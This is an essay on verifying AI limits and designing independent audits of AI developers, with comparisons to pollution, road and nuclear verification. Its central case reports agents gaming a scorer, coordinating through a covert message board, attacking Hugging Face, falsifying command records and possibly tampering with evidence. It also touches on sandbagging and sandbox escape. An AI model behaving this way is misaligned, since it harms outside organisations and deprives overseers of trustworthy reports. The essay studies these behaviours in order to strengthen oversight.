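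Baker and colleagues accept that limiting compute cannot keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They think verification should cover the newest and most capable models, so that governments can learn what those models can do and prepare defences before others catch up. Governments could gain more time by also limiting chip production or expensive research, at considerable cost. This reply is reasonable for dangers that defences can handle, such as AI-assisted hacking. It is much weaker for systems that could escape human control, because a delay helps only if somebody learns to control them in the meantime.

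Countries could check limits on future AI models much more effectively than limits on models already released, because nobody can recall every copy of a released model. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would keep current AI applications available while halting the development of more dangerous ones. Their draft also forbids further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ calculations, but 29 H100 chips could do that many in 100 days, and inspectors would be unlikely to find so few. For future models, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the trained files inside closely monitored data centres.

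Governments also fear that inspectors will steal secrets or learn which buildings to attack. Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make checks credible without exposing state or company secrets. Examples include the shared data centre, the hashes, and some mathematical methods that can prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. As for attacks, Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

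Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, also calls for independent checks that protect trade secrets. But Dong thinks it naive to expect verification to take the politics out of technology, because countries will still disagree about where to draw red lines and where the test data should come from. The methods that protect secrets best are also the least developed. An agreement starting next year would therefore rely mostly on inspectors visiting data centres, and governments would have to accept that the inspectors would see more than they should need to once those methods are ready.

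## Who should audit AI developers, and who should pay?

An auditor has to go into an AI company to learn how carefully it tests its models and what its managers do when a test goes badly, because counting its chips reveals little about either. In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. AI evaluators often work on the same terms, under contract with the developers whose models they assess.

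### How an AI audit works

Suppose a developer claims that its AI agents cannot escape the sandbox, the closed-off computer environment where it tests them. The auditor needs a standard that the developer could fail, such as "no agent can send data to another agent, or to any outside server not on an approved list." "Agents are securely isolated" is too vague. Someone other than the developer should write the standard, since a company that writes its own can pick one it already meets.

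The auditor also needs access to the model, the sandbox, the logs and the staff. She could give several thousand agents a task with no honest solution and see whether any leave the sandbox to look for a way to cheat. She could check old logs to see whether alarms had gone off before and whether anyone had looked into them. Interviews might reveal that engineers lose a bonus if they delay a launch to fix a leak. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has written guidelines with colleagues that recommend examining a company's incentives as well as its technology.

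The auditor's report should explain what she tested, what she found and what she could not see. If agents escaped, the developer gets a deadline for repairs, and the auditor then repeats the test. Auditors seldom have the power to decide whether the developer may keep running agents in the meantime, so that decision falls to a regulator or, if there is none, to the developer.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, combined several of these steps when it reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs that the model was doing badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI also filled in an "assurance checklist", whose answers made METR more confident in its results. An auditor who relies on such answers is still partly trusting the company.

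### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

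OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators faced the same problems of access that an auditor would, although this was not a full audit because they did not measure OpenAI against a standard. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

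Reading the agents' private reasoning allowed the investigators to reconstruct the attack in detail. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check for completeness, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Any audit should include this kind of check, because a company that supplies only the suspicious records can mislead an auditor without meaning to.

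Other questions were outside the investigators' agreed scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A regulator would want to know why the company's monitoring missed the attack, but that was not among the seven questions the investigators had agreed to. They also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The scope also excluded agents' use of unapproved message boards since May and their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

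The investigators also could not test how the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents would behave under different instructions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not access it either.

Even the records they did get were not fully reliable. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR found were small experiments, and it saw no sign that agents had altered the message board. But agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July, so METR could not rule out tampering, though it thought it unlikely. An AI auditor therefore has to allow for falsification by the AI system itself, as well as by managers, which financial auditors already know can happen.

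The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators could not rule out that their analysis agents had lied to them. Using a rival company's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to show its secrets to a competitor's system.

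#### Independence without a fee

OpenAI could remove any information from the report that was not already public, apart from the general terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. Other audits could copy this arrangement, because it lets the auditor warn readers about a serious omission without revealing what was removed.

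METR admitted that a more subtle pressure affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction. While drafting, its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions. California State Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had described the same pressure to her: "we want them to let us back in."

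A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, argued against calling the work independent, because OpenAI could withdraw its cooperation at any time. The commenter wanted investigators with the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Board can demand records and decides for itself what to examine and publish. Aircraft makers help it with technical facts but do not control the report.

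That criticism of the terms seems right, although the investigators used them well. Without METR and Redwood, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, and OpenAI twice invited them back when their data proved inadequate. METR refused a fee, but it still wasn't independent because it needed OpenAI's permission to enter, and access can be as valuable to an AI evaluator as money.

Shortly before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR proposed that AI companies keep a log of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that independent researchers would ideally carry out or at least review these investigations. A company could still decide which incidents were the worst, unless a rule defined them in advance. For example, any intrusion into another organisation's computers could automatically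 trigger an outside investigation.

### What current schemes guarantee

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could watch a problem develop, whereas METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack. The evaluators could also see how managers respond to a bad result. But the promises are voluntary, so either company could later narrow the access or end it.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Access | What can follow a bad result |
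|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation | OpenAI | What OpenAI agreed to provide | OpenAI decides |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | Continuing and employee-like, by promise | The developer decides |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | What the developer agrees to | No automatic order to stop |
| White House accord | The developer | By voluntary agreement | Criticism, but no legal penalty under the accord |
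| EU AI Act, most capable general models | The developer, but the European Commission can also appoint experts | The Commission can demand access to the model | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI models under a framework run by the state's Government Operations Agency. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Registration may keep out some unqualified firms, but it does not give qualified auditors access to AI developers' laboratories.

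An earlier version of SB 813 gave the state a larger role in setting standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state commission would have published a minimum standard based on California law and a stricter one based on the best current practice. Two levels would help with a fast-changing technology, since officials could require the minimum while they tried out stricter tests.

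Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed both laws, also asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies developing the most powerful systems and whether to define an adequate audit. If California did both, a developer could no longer satisfy the state with a short visit from an evaluator who saw only what the company chose to show. In Congress, the proposed Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law. O'Shaughnessy thinks an international system of evaluation will be very hard to create until the United States has a national one.

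The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Congress had no part in it, and a company that ignored its auditor would break its promise without breaking the law.

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority much stronger powers. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could pose serious risks on a large scale. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice. Under the code, it normally brings in independent evaluators, whom it chooses itself, and publishes summaries of its safety reports where needed to limit risk. But the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover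 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff, and to use evaluators who have full control over what they write. The authority to publish also matters for the next evaluation, because other evaluators can judge the quality of the work only if they can read it.

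### Auditing factories in Gujarat

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to collect and analyse the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their figures.

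Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories in a new system and left the others in the old one. The new system had four features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
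- A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

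Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal pollution limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The problem was worse for some pollutants. According to University of Chicago Urban Labs, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%.

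The new system, in which factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors, reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully about the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that lets researchers combine different pollutants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest factories improved the most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had lost their electricity or water at least once because of violations, so polluters had reason to fear a truthful report.

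Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not determine how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence did not come from random assignment. They also explain why the changes may depend on each other. A factory could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks.

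### Auditing roads in Indonesia

Members of the public might monitor a project better than professionals, because they have to live with the result. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Olken told some villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project, instead of the usual chance of about 4%, and would read out their findings at an open village meeting. In other villages, he sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. Some invitations came with an anonymous comment form.

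Engineers measured corruption by digging samples out of the finished roads, estimating what the materials and labour had cost, and comparing this with the officials' accounts. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced that share by about eight percentage points. Invitations increased attendance by about 40%, but their overall effect on missing money was small and not statistically significant.

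This is partly because of what villagers could see. Invitations reduced theft from wages, which workers had a personal reason to check. They had no effect on theft of materials, and materials made up about three-quarters of the cost. Each villager gained little from investigating the gravel and could leave the job to someone else. Village leaders also steered comment forms to their supporters, but the forms reduced missing spending when schools handed them out.

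Government auditors had weaknesses too. In villages that expected an audit, almost 20% of the spending was still missing, and officials gave more project jobs to their relatives. Most of the auditors' findings concerned faulty procedures and would not have proved a crime.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed Olken's data and concluded that audits may have discouraged villagers from monitoring. The table shows the average share of spending that was missing. It includes only invitations that schools handed out, with or without comment forms.

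| | No guaranteed audit | Guaranteed audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Invitations distributed through schools worked nearly as well as an audit in villages that were not certain to be audited, but added nothing in villages that were. People in audited villages were also less likely to attend meetings or raise problems, perhaps because they thought the auditors would deal with the problems. These findings are a reason for caution about combining audits with invitations, but they are weaker evidence than Olken's main result. Gonzalez and colleagues divided the villages into smaller groups after the experiment, and they found no such benefit when village heads distributed the invitations.

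### From factories to laboratories

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Siegel-Singh compares present arrangements to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for a favourable credit rating. The experiment in Gujarat supports a common fund only when combined with random assignment and repeated measurements. METR's experience adds another reason not to rely on the fund alone. If developers could still turn away an evaluator who had annoyed them, evaluators would remain careful about what they wrote.

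An independent public body should therefore assign the evaluators, and developers should be able to refuse them only for a proven conflict of interest. The body would draw from a list of qualified teams and leave out anyone who had recently worked for the developer or one of its competitors. Each developer could contribute to the fund in proportion to the computing it uses. If the United States and China shared a limit, a body run by either government would not be enough, because the other would doubt the results.

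Repeating the measurements is harder with AI. A pollution sample taken from the same chimney ten days later should give a similar result, and the independent engineers used the same equipment as the auditors. A second team could rerun some AI tests in the same way, such as whether a model can break into a particular practice network, and the fund could pay evaluators for accuracy on those. But if one evaluator thinks a model would behave well in a situation that nobody has tested, and a second evaluator disagrees, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. Paying for accuracy in such cases could push evaluators to say whatever they expect the second team to say.

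There would also be fewer AI audits to recheck than there were readings in Gujarat. If each reading in Gujarat had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsified ten had about an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. An AI evaluator might carry out only two audits a year. If the public body rechecked 20% of whole audits, the chance that it would recheck at least one of those two would be 36%. It would do better to recheck a few randomly chosen tests from every audit.

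Embedded evaluators who work with a developer's staff for two years may start to see things the staff's way. The Gujarat auditors did not have this problem because they spent only about three days a year at each factory. Replacing evaluators regularly would help, but new evaluators need time to learn the systems. METR's team needed three visits just to understand the data from one incident. The public body could replace half of each team every year, so that every team has some members who know the systems and some who have not yet grown close to the staff.

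The experiments also depended on people knowing how to comply. A factory can install a filter, and a village can buy the gravel it has paid for. But a developer may learn from an honest audit that its agents sometimes attack other companies and still have no reliable way to prevent the attacks. The audit can then reduce the danger only if the developer has to limit what the agents do or stop running them.

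#### Where the public can help

Most people could not check a training run any better than Olken's villagers could check the depth of a road. But the villagers did notice missing wages, and some groups can likewise notice problems with AI. Employees know whether managers ignored a warning, users notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and companies such as Hugging Face find intruders in their own systems. Auditors should have to collect reports from these groups through a channel that the developer does not control. The comment forms in Indonesia show why the channel should be independent.

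Members of the public could also help set the standard, for instance through a citizens' assembly that decides how much risk of an escape is acceptable. About three in four Californians said in a 2026 survey that the government should require tests of advanced AI models, which suggests many would want a say in what the tests are for. The public could then question auditors, at least about findings that are safe to disclose, at an open meeting like those villagers held in Indonesia.

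### Objections to mandatory audits

O'Shaughnessy warns that when an audit exists only to satisfy a law, companies tend to do the minimum. Staff then treat the auditor as an obstacle and are harder to persuade to make deeper changes. Gujarat's old system was an extreme case: the law required audits, and many of the reports were worthless. But reporting improved greatly under the new system, where audits were still mandatory, so the requirement itself was not what had made the old audits useless. Bauer-Kahan sees more danger in voluntary tests that companies perform to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

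The risk of box-ticking would still be greater in AI than in pollution control. If a standard lists 50 tests, developers will be tempted to prepare for those 50, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Auditors should therefore keep some tests secret until they run them, and should have the right to follow unexpected leads. METR had to work through a fixed list of questions, but an investigator who finds one break-in should be able to look for others.

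Another objection is that too few people are qualified. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues think a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. AI companies can also hire away the best evaluators. In Gujarat, more audit firms wanted to join the new system than the researchers could use, partly because it paid well. But those firms already knew how to measure pollution, and higher fees cannot produce experienced AI evaluators within a few months.

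The shortage is less serious if governments require full audits only of the most powerful developers. Ten companies with ten resident evaluators each would need 100 people. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $50 million a year, which large AI developers could easily afford. Governments could train more evaluators in the meantime. They should not accept unqualified auditors to meet a deadline, because a poor audit can be worse than none if people trust it.

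The most worrying possibility is that a developer passes its audit and people relax too soon. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping from its sandbox. An auditor who tests 100 agents would see no escapes about 90% of the time. If the developer then runs 20,000 agents, about 20 would escape. The auditor would have to test around 3,000 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing an escape, and that assumes agents behave the same in the audit as in ordinary use. The agents at OpenAI became much more capable when they worked together, so testing them one at a time could miss the danger.

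Auditors can reduce this problem by reporting the largest risk that their tests could have missed, instead of a simple pass. In the example, the auditor who saw no escapes among 100 agents could say with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 3% per agent. That would not reassure a developer planning to run 20,000 agents. The approval should also expire when the developer changes the model substantially, gives it new tools or runs many more copies than the auditor tested.

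## How can the public check limits when the evidence is secret?

An auditor can publish the largest risk that her tests could have missed, but readers have to trust that she ran the tests properly, because she cannot safely show them everything she saw. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Attackers can use a description of an unrepaired security flaw to find where to break in, and a government can use a warhead design to help build a warhead.

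If only insiders can check a limit, the public has to trust the people the limit is meant to restrain. When METR published its findings on OpenAI's agents, readers had only METR's word that the deleted passages would not have changed the conclusions. Developers can also claim secrecy to hide something embarrassing. No method removes the conflict between secrecy and public checking, but several reduce how much people have to take on trust.

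### Showing one fact and hiding the rest

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that receives inspectors may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will do the job. Challenge inspections have more detailed rules, called managed access. The host can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings instead of searching them all.

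A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is hiding nothing forbidden. For example, if it covers a production line, it might let inspectors swab the drain. The inspectors report how much access they had, so other members can judge a refusal. Since no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, governments have tried these rules only in exercises.

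Scher and Thiergart describe a similar approach for AI models. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved. An inspector could use it to test a model without copying the model or showing the developer the test questions. Scher and Thiergart's doubts about the security of existing chips apply here too.

### A warhead that nobody may look at

Managed access does not help when the secret is the thing an inspector has to check. Past agreements between Washington and Moscow counted deployed weapons by their missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easy to see. A treaty on stored warheads would need a way to recognise a real one, because a government could otherwise hand over dummies for dismantling. The usual proposal is a machine that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. The host country worries that the machine will leak the measurement,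 and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it.

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding the secret measurement, and they developed the idea in *Nature* in 2014. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice wants to convince Bob that her two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts those. If he finds 649 marbles in both, he can be fairly confident that the bags were equal, but he can't tell whether they held 20 marbles each or 50. If Alice had made one pair unequal to hide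 a difference between the bags, there was only a one in ten chance that Bob would have left that pair uncounted.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through an object, and those that get through leave bubbles in detectors behind it. The detectors have no electronics for either side to tamper with. An inspection would go as follows:

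1. The inspector picks a reference warhead that she has good reason to think is real, and the host claims that the other warheads are identical to it.
2. Both sides agree on the number of bubbles that the beam should produce with nothing in the way, such as 1,200.
3. While the inspector is away, the host prepares a set of detectors for each warhead and puts in as many bubbles as the warhead will block. If 700 would appear behind a certain part of a genuine warhead, the host adds 500 there in advance.
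4. The inspector chooses the angle of the warheads and decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead.
5. The host turns on the beam, both sides measure its strength with their own instruments, and they count the bubbles.

If the warheads are identical, every detector shows a count of about 1,200, the same as with nothing in the beam, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. To pass off a fake, the host needs detectors that match it, and the inspector has to pair those detectors with the fake by chance. Suppose nine of ten warheads are fakes, and the host prepares nine sets of detectors for them and one for the real reference. The inspector gives the reference the right set one time in ten. Otherwise, random variation in the counts might hide the mismatch 10% of the time. The host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second, independent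 round would reduce that to less than 4%.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on stacks of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood. An identical stack produced flat counts. They clearly detected three altered stacks, including a mirror image of the original. The evidence was weaker for a fourth, in which they had replaced a single steel cube with an aluminium one. A genuine stack would produce a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so an inspector would want to repeat the test. The experiment used no nuclear material.

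At Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the idea in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They pointed out that the test shows only that objects are alike, so a host could pass with ten empty containers unless the reference warhead was real. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes getting a real one by having inspectors and hosts visit a missile base unannounced and take a weapon at random, since a government is unlikely to put dummies on the missiles it relies on. A malfunction could also expose an honest host's secrets. If the beam did not switch on, the detectors would show only the bubbles the host had added, which form a negative of the secret picture.

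Marleau and colleagues also noted that a zero-knowledge proof in cryptography convinces only the person who took part, because that person could have made up the record of the exchange. In arms control, outsiders want to know that the two sides aren't faking the result together. A photograph of detectors that all show 1,200 bubbles would not prove that the inspector had chosen them at random. She would have to make that choice where others could watch, perhaps by rolling dice on camera.

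Governments could not simply adopt the method today. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* stated that the best way to verify warheads was still not fully worked out, despite decades of research.

### Fixing the record

It is easier to prove that nobody has changed a record. A developer can publish a hash of its logs, the short code described earlier that changes if anyone alters the data. If an auditor asks for the logs a year later, she hashes them again and compares the result with the published code. Cryptographers call this a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the published code must reveal nothing about the contents, and the developer must be unable to find different contents that produce the same code. A hash alone can reveal contents that are easy to guess. If the log might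 contain only the words "no incidents", outsiders could hash that phrase and see whether it matched. The developer therefore adds a long random number to the log before hashing it, and keeps the number secret until the audit.

A developer can also put each day's fingerprint into the next day's log. Anyone who altered Monday's entry would have to alter every later entry too, and the new fingerprints would not match the published ones. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs only three kilobytes of proof. The design combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint covers the whole log. An auditor can check a single entry by following about 27 of these steps, without seeing the other entries.

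The web already depends on a public log of this kind. Browsers use digital certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and a system called Certificate Transparency records billions of these certificates so that anyone can look for forgeries. Some browsers reject a certificate that is not in a log. Similarly, a treaty could bar cloud companies from running a large model whose training records have no published fingerprint. Outsiders would need to compare their copies of the log, in case the developer showed different versions to different people.

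Fingerprints would have helped after the attack on Hugging Face. METR could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. If the system had sent a fingerprint of the board to an outside server every hour, the fingerprints would have revealed changes to messages from earlier hours. They would not have revealed that agents had disguised their commands in the transcripts, because those records were false from the start.

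A commitment can also stop a developer from switching models after an audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit and then quietly replaces its model. If the company has published a fingerprint of the audited model, customers can demand proof that their answers came from that model. In the paper's workflow, the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could train one to pass the test. For a public limit, the company should commit before it sees the data.

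Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, applied this approach to model training. For every update to the model, their program adds a signed record to a chain, with a fingerprint of the model before and after the update. It also repeats randomly chosen updates to check them. For a model with two billion adjustable numbers, the program increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. They consider full zero-knowledge proofs too slow for this, since one such method takes up to a second per update for a model 200 times smaller.

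The researchers have not tested their program on a model with more than two billion parameters, and the largest models are hundreds of times bigger. The fast version also assumes that a dishonest developer cannot take apart the hidden software that signs the records. That assumption may be reasonable for the research leaderboard they built, but relying on it against a government would be risky.

### Drawing lots in public

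Once the records are fixed, officials can use a public random draw to choose which to check. In Colorado's election audits, each county first submits its record of how the machines read every ballot, along with a hash of that record. State officials then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce 20 digits, which software uses to select the paper ballots that counties must compare with the machine records. Officials don't know the draw when the records are submitted, so they can't alter a record to suit it, and voters can follow the check without learning how anyone voted.

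An AI agreement could use the same order. Suppose a country has declared 200 data centres, four of which are breaking the limit, and inspectors visit 60 that they draw at random. The chance that they miss all four is

(140/200) × (139/199) × (138/198) × (137/197) ≈ 0.24

so they visit at least one violator with probability 76%. That is also the chance of detecting a violation if an inspection always recognises one. The table shows how the result changes if inspectors recognise a violation only half the time, or if only one site is breaking the limit.

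| Sites inspected out of 200 | Four violations, always recognised | Four violations, recognised half the time | One violation, always recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 19% | 10% |
| 60 | 76% | 48% | 30% |
| 105 | 95% | 71% | 53% |

A new draw every year would also help. If the four violations continued and inspectors always recognised them, 60 visits a year for three years would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. But the draw covers only declared sites, so it cannot pick a hidden one.

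Rival governments that may not trust each other to pick a site at random could each choose a secret number and publish its cryptographic fingerprint, then reveal both numbers and add them. With sites numbered from 0 to 199, an American 137 and a Chinese 118 give 255, and subtracting 200 leaves site 55. If either side chose its number at random, the other could not steer the result. A citizens' assembly could add a third number to reassure the public that the two governments had not agreed on the result beforehand. The side that reveals last could refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the outcome, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a breach.

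The public can watch such a draw without knowing where the sites are. Each government would publish a numbered list of fingerprints, one for each declaration. If number 55 were drawn, inspectors would open that declaration and confirm that it matched its fingerprint. Announcing the draw gives the host some warning, which is serious if the host can move chips overnight but less serious for records, since their fingerprints are already public. *OVIG* (2026) uses this order to check AI training. The developer finishes the run and posts its commitments before a random draw decides which intervals to verify. The scheme relies on most of the checking committee being honest, and it does not keep the data private in a dispute.

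### People who may see the secrets

Some findings cannot be reduced to a fingerprint or a count, such as whether a developer's managers took a warning seriously. A few representatives could see the evidence for such findings on everyone's behalf, as juries occasionally do. In 2014 a London court tried Erol Incedal on terrorism charges, mostly in closed sessions. The jurors heard evidence withheld from the public, and a few journalists attended some of the closed sessions but could not report them. The first jury could not agree on the main charge, and a second acquitted him of it in 2015. Ordinary people can evidently hear secret evidence and still decide against the government, although the public never learned why this jury did.

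Legislators have more time than jurors, but the government can still delay or obstruct their work. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but Parliament and the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. In the United States, a Senate committee spent years examining the CIA's treatment of prisoners, drawing on more than six million pages of records. CIA officers searched computers that the agency had set aside for the committee's staff. The committee was still able to publish a summary of about 500 pages in 2014, partly because it had its own staff and enough political influence to resist the agency.

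A citizens' assembly could appoint a similar panel for AI. It might draw 12 willing members by lot, and the government would check their backgrounds before letting them see secrets. British authorities can already check jurors this way in some national security cases. Officials could use the checks to remove awkward people, so a judge should review every rejection. The panel would also need to choose its own technical staff, because its members could not interpret training logs by themselves.

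The assembly could give the panel a few questions to answer in public. Did the auditors get all the access they asked for? Does the published report leave out anything that would change a reader's conclusion? Did the developer meet the assembly's standard? The panel would publish its answers, an explanation and the number of members who disagreed. Officials could delete secret facts from the explanation but could not change or delay the answers. The panel should see only what it needs to answer its questions, because if each of its 12 members had a 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%.

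Lafont's objection to citizens' assemblies applies even more strongly to a security-cleared panel. She would let an assembly start a public debate because outsiders can examine its reasons, but many of the panel's reasons would be secret. The panel is therefore better suited to vouching for an audit than to deciding how much risk the country should accept. It would also do little to reassure a rival. The United States and China are very unlikely to let each other's citizens examine their most secret models, so each panel could vouch only for its own country.

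### Inspection by the people

Citizens can also report what they see. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1946 that citizens might help monitor nuclear weapons, and Lewis Bohn, Seymour Melman and others developed the idea in the 1950s. In *World Peace Through World Law*, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a rule that would require anyone who knew of a violation to tell a UN inspection service. The UN would offer rewards and asylum, and governments could not punish informants. Szilard later proposed a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and get back if the report proved false.

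Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, revived the idea after the Cold War. His *Societal Verification* (1993) defines the term as any monitoring of a treaty that relies on the community instead of specialist equipment. He thought such equipment was unlikely ever to catch all cheating. He wrote that checks that are 90% to 95% effective are generally acceptable for other weapons, but that a complete ban on nuclear weapons needs almost no error, because a few hidden warheads could give a government considerable power. The treaty would therefore require every member to make reporting violations a legal right and duty. Scientists could also keep a register of colleagues with relevant skills and notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing.

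Rotblat cited a 1958 poll in six democracies, where at least half of those interviewed in each country said they would report secret bomb-making. The figure was 84% among scientists and engineers and 69% among everyone else. People may be less willing to report in practice than they say in a poll, and the poll did not cover any dictatorships.

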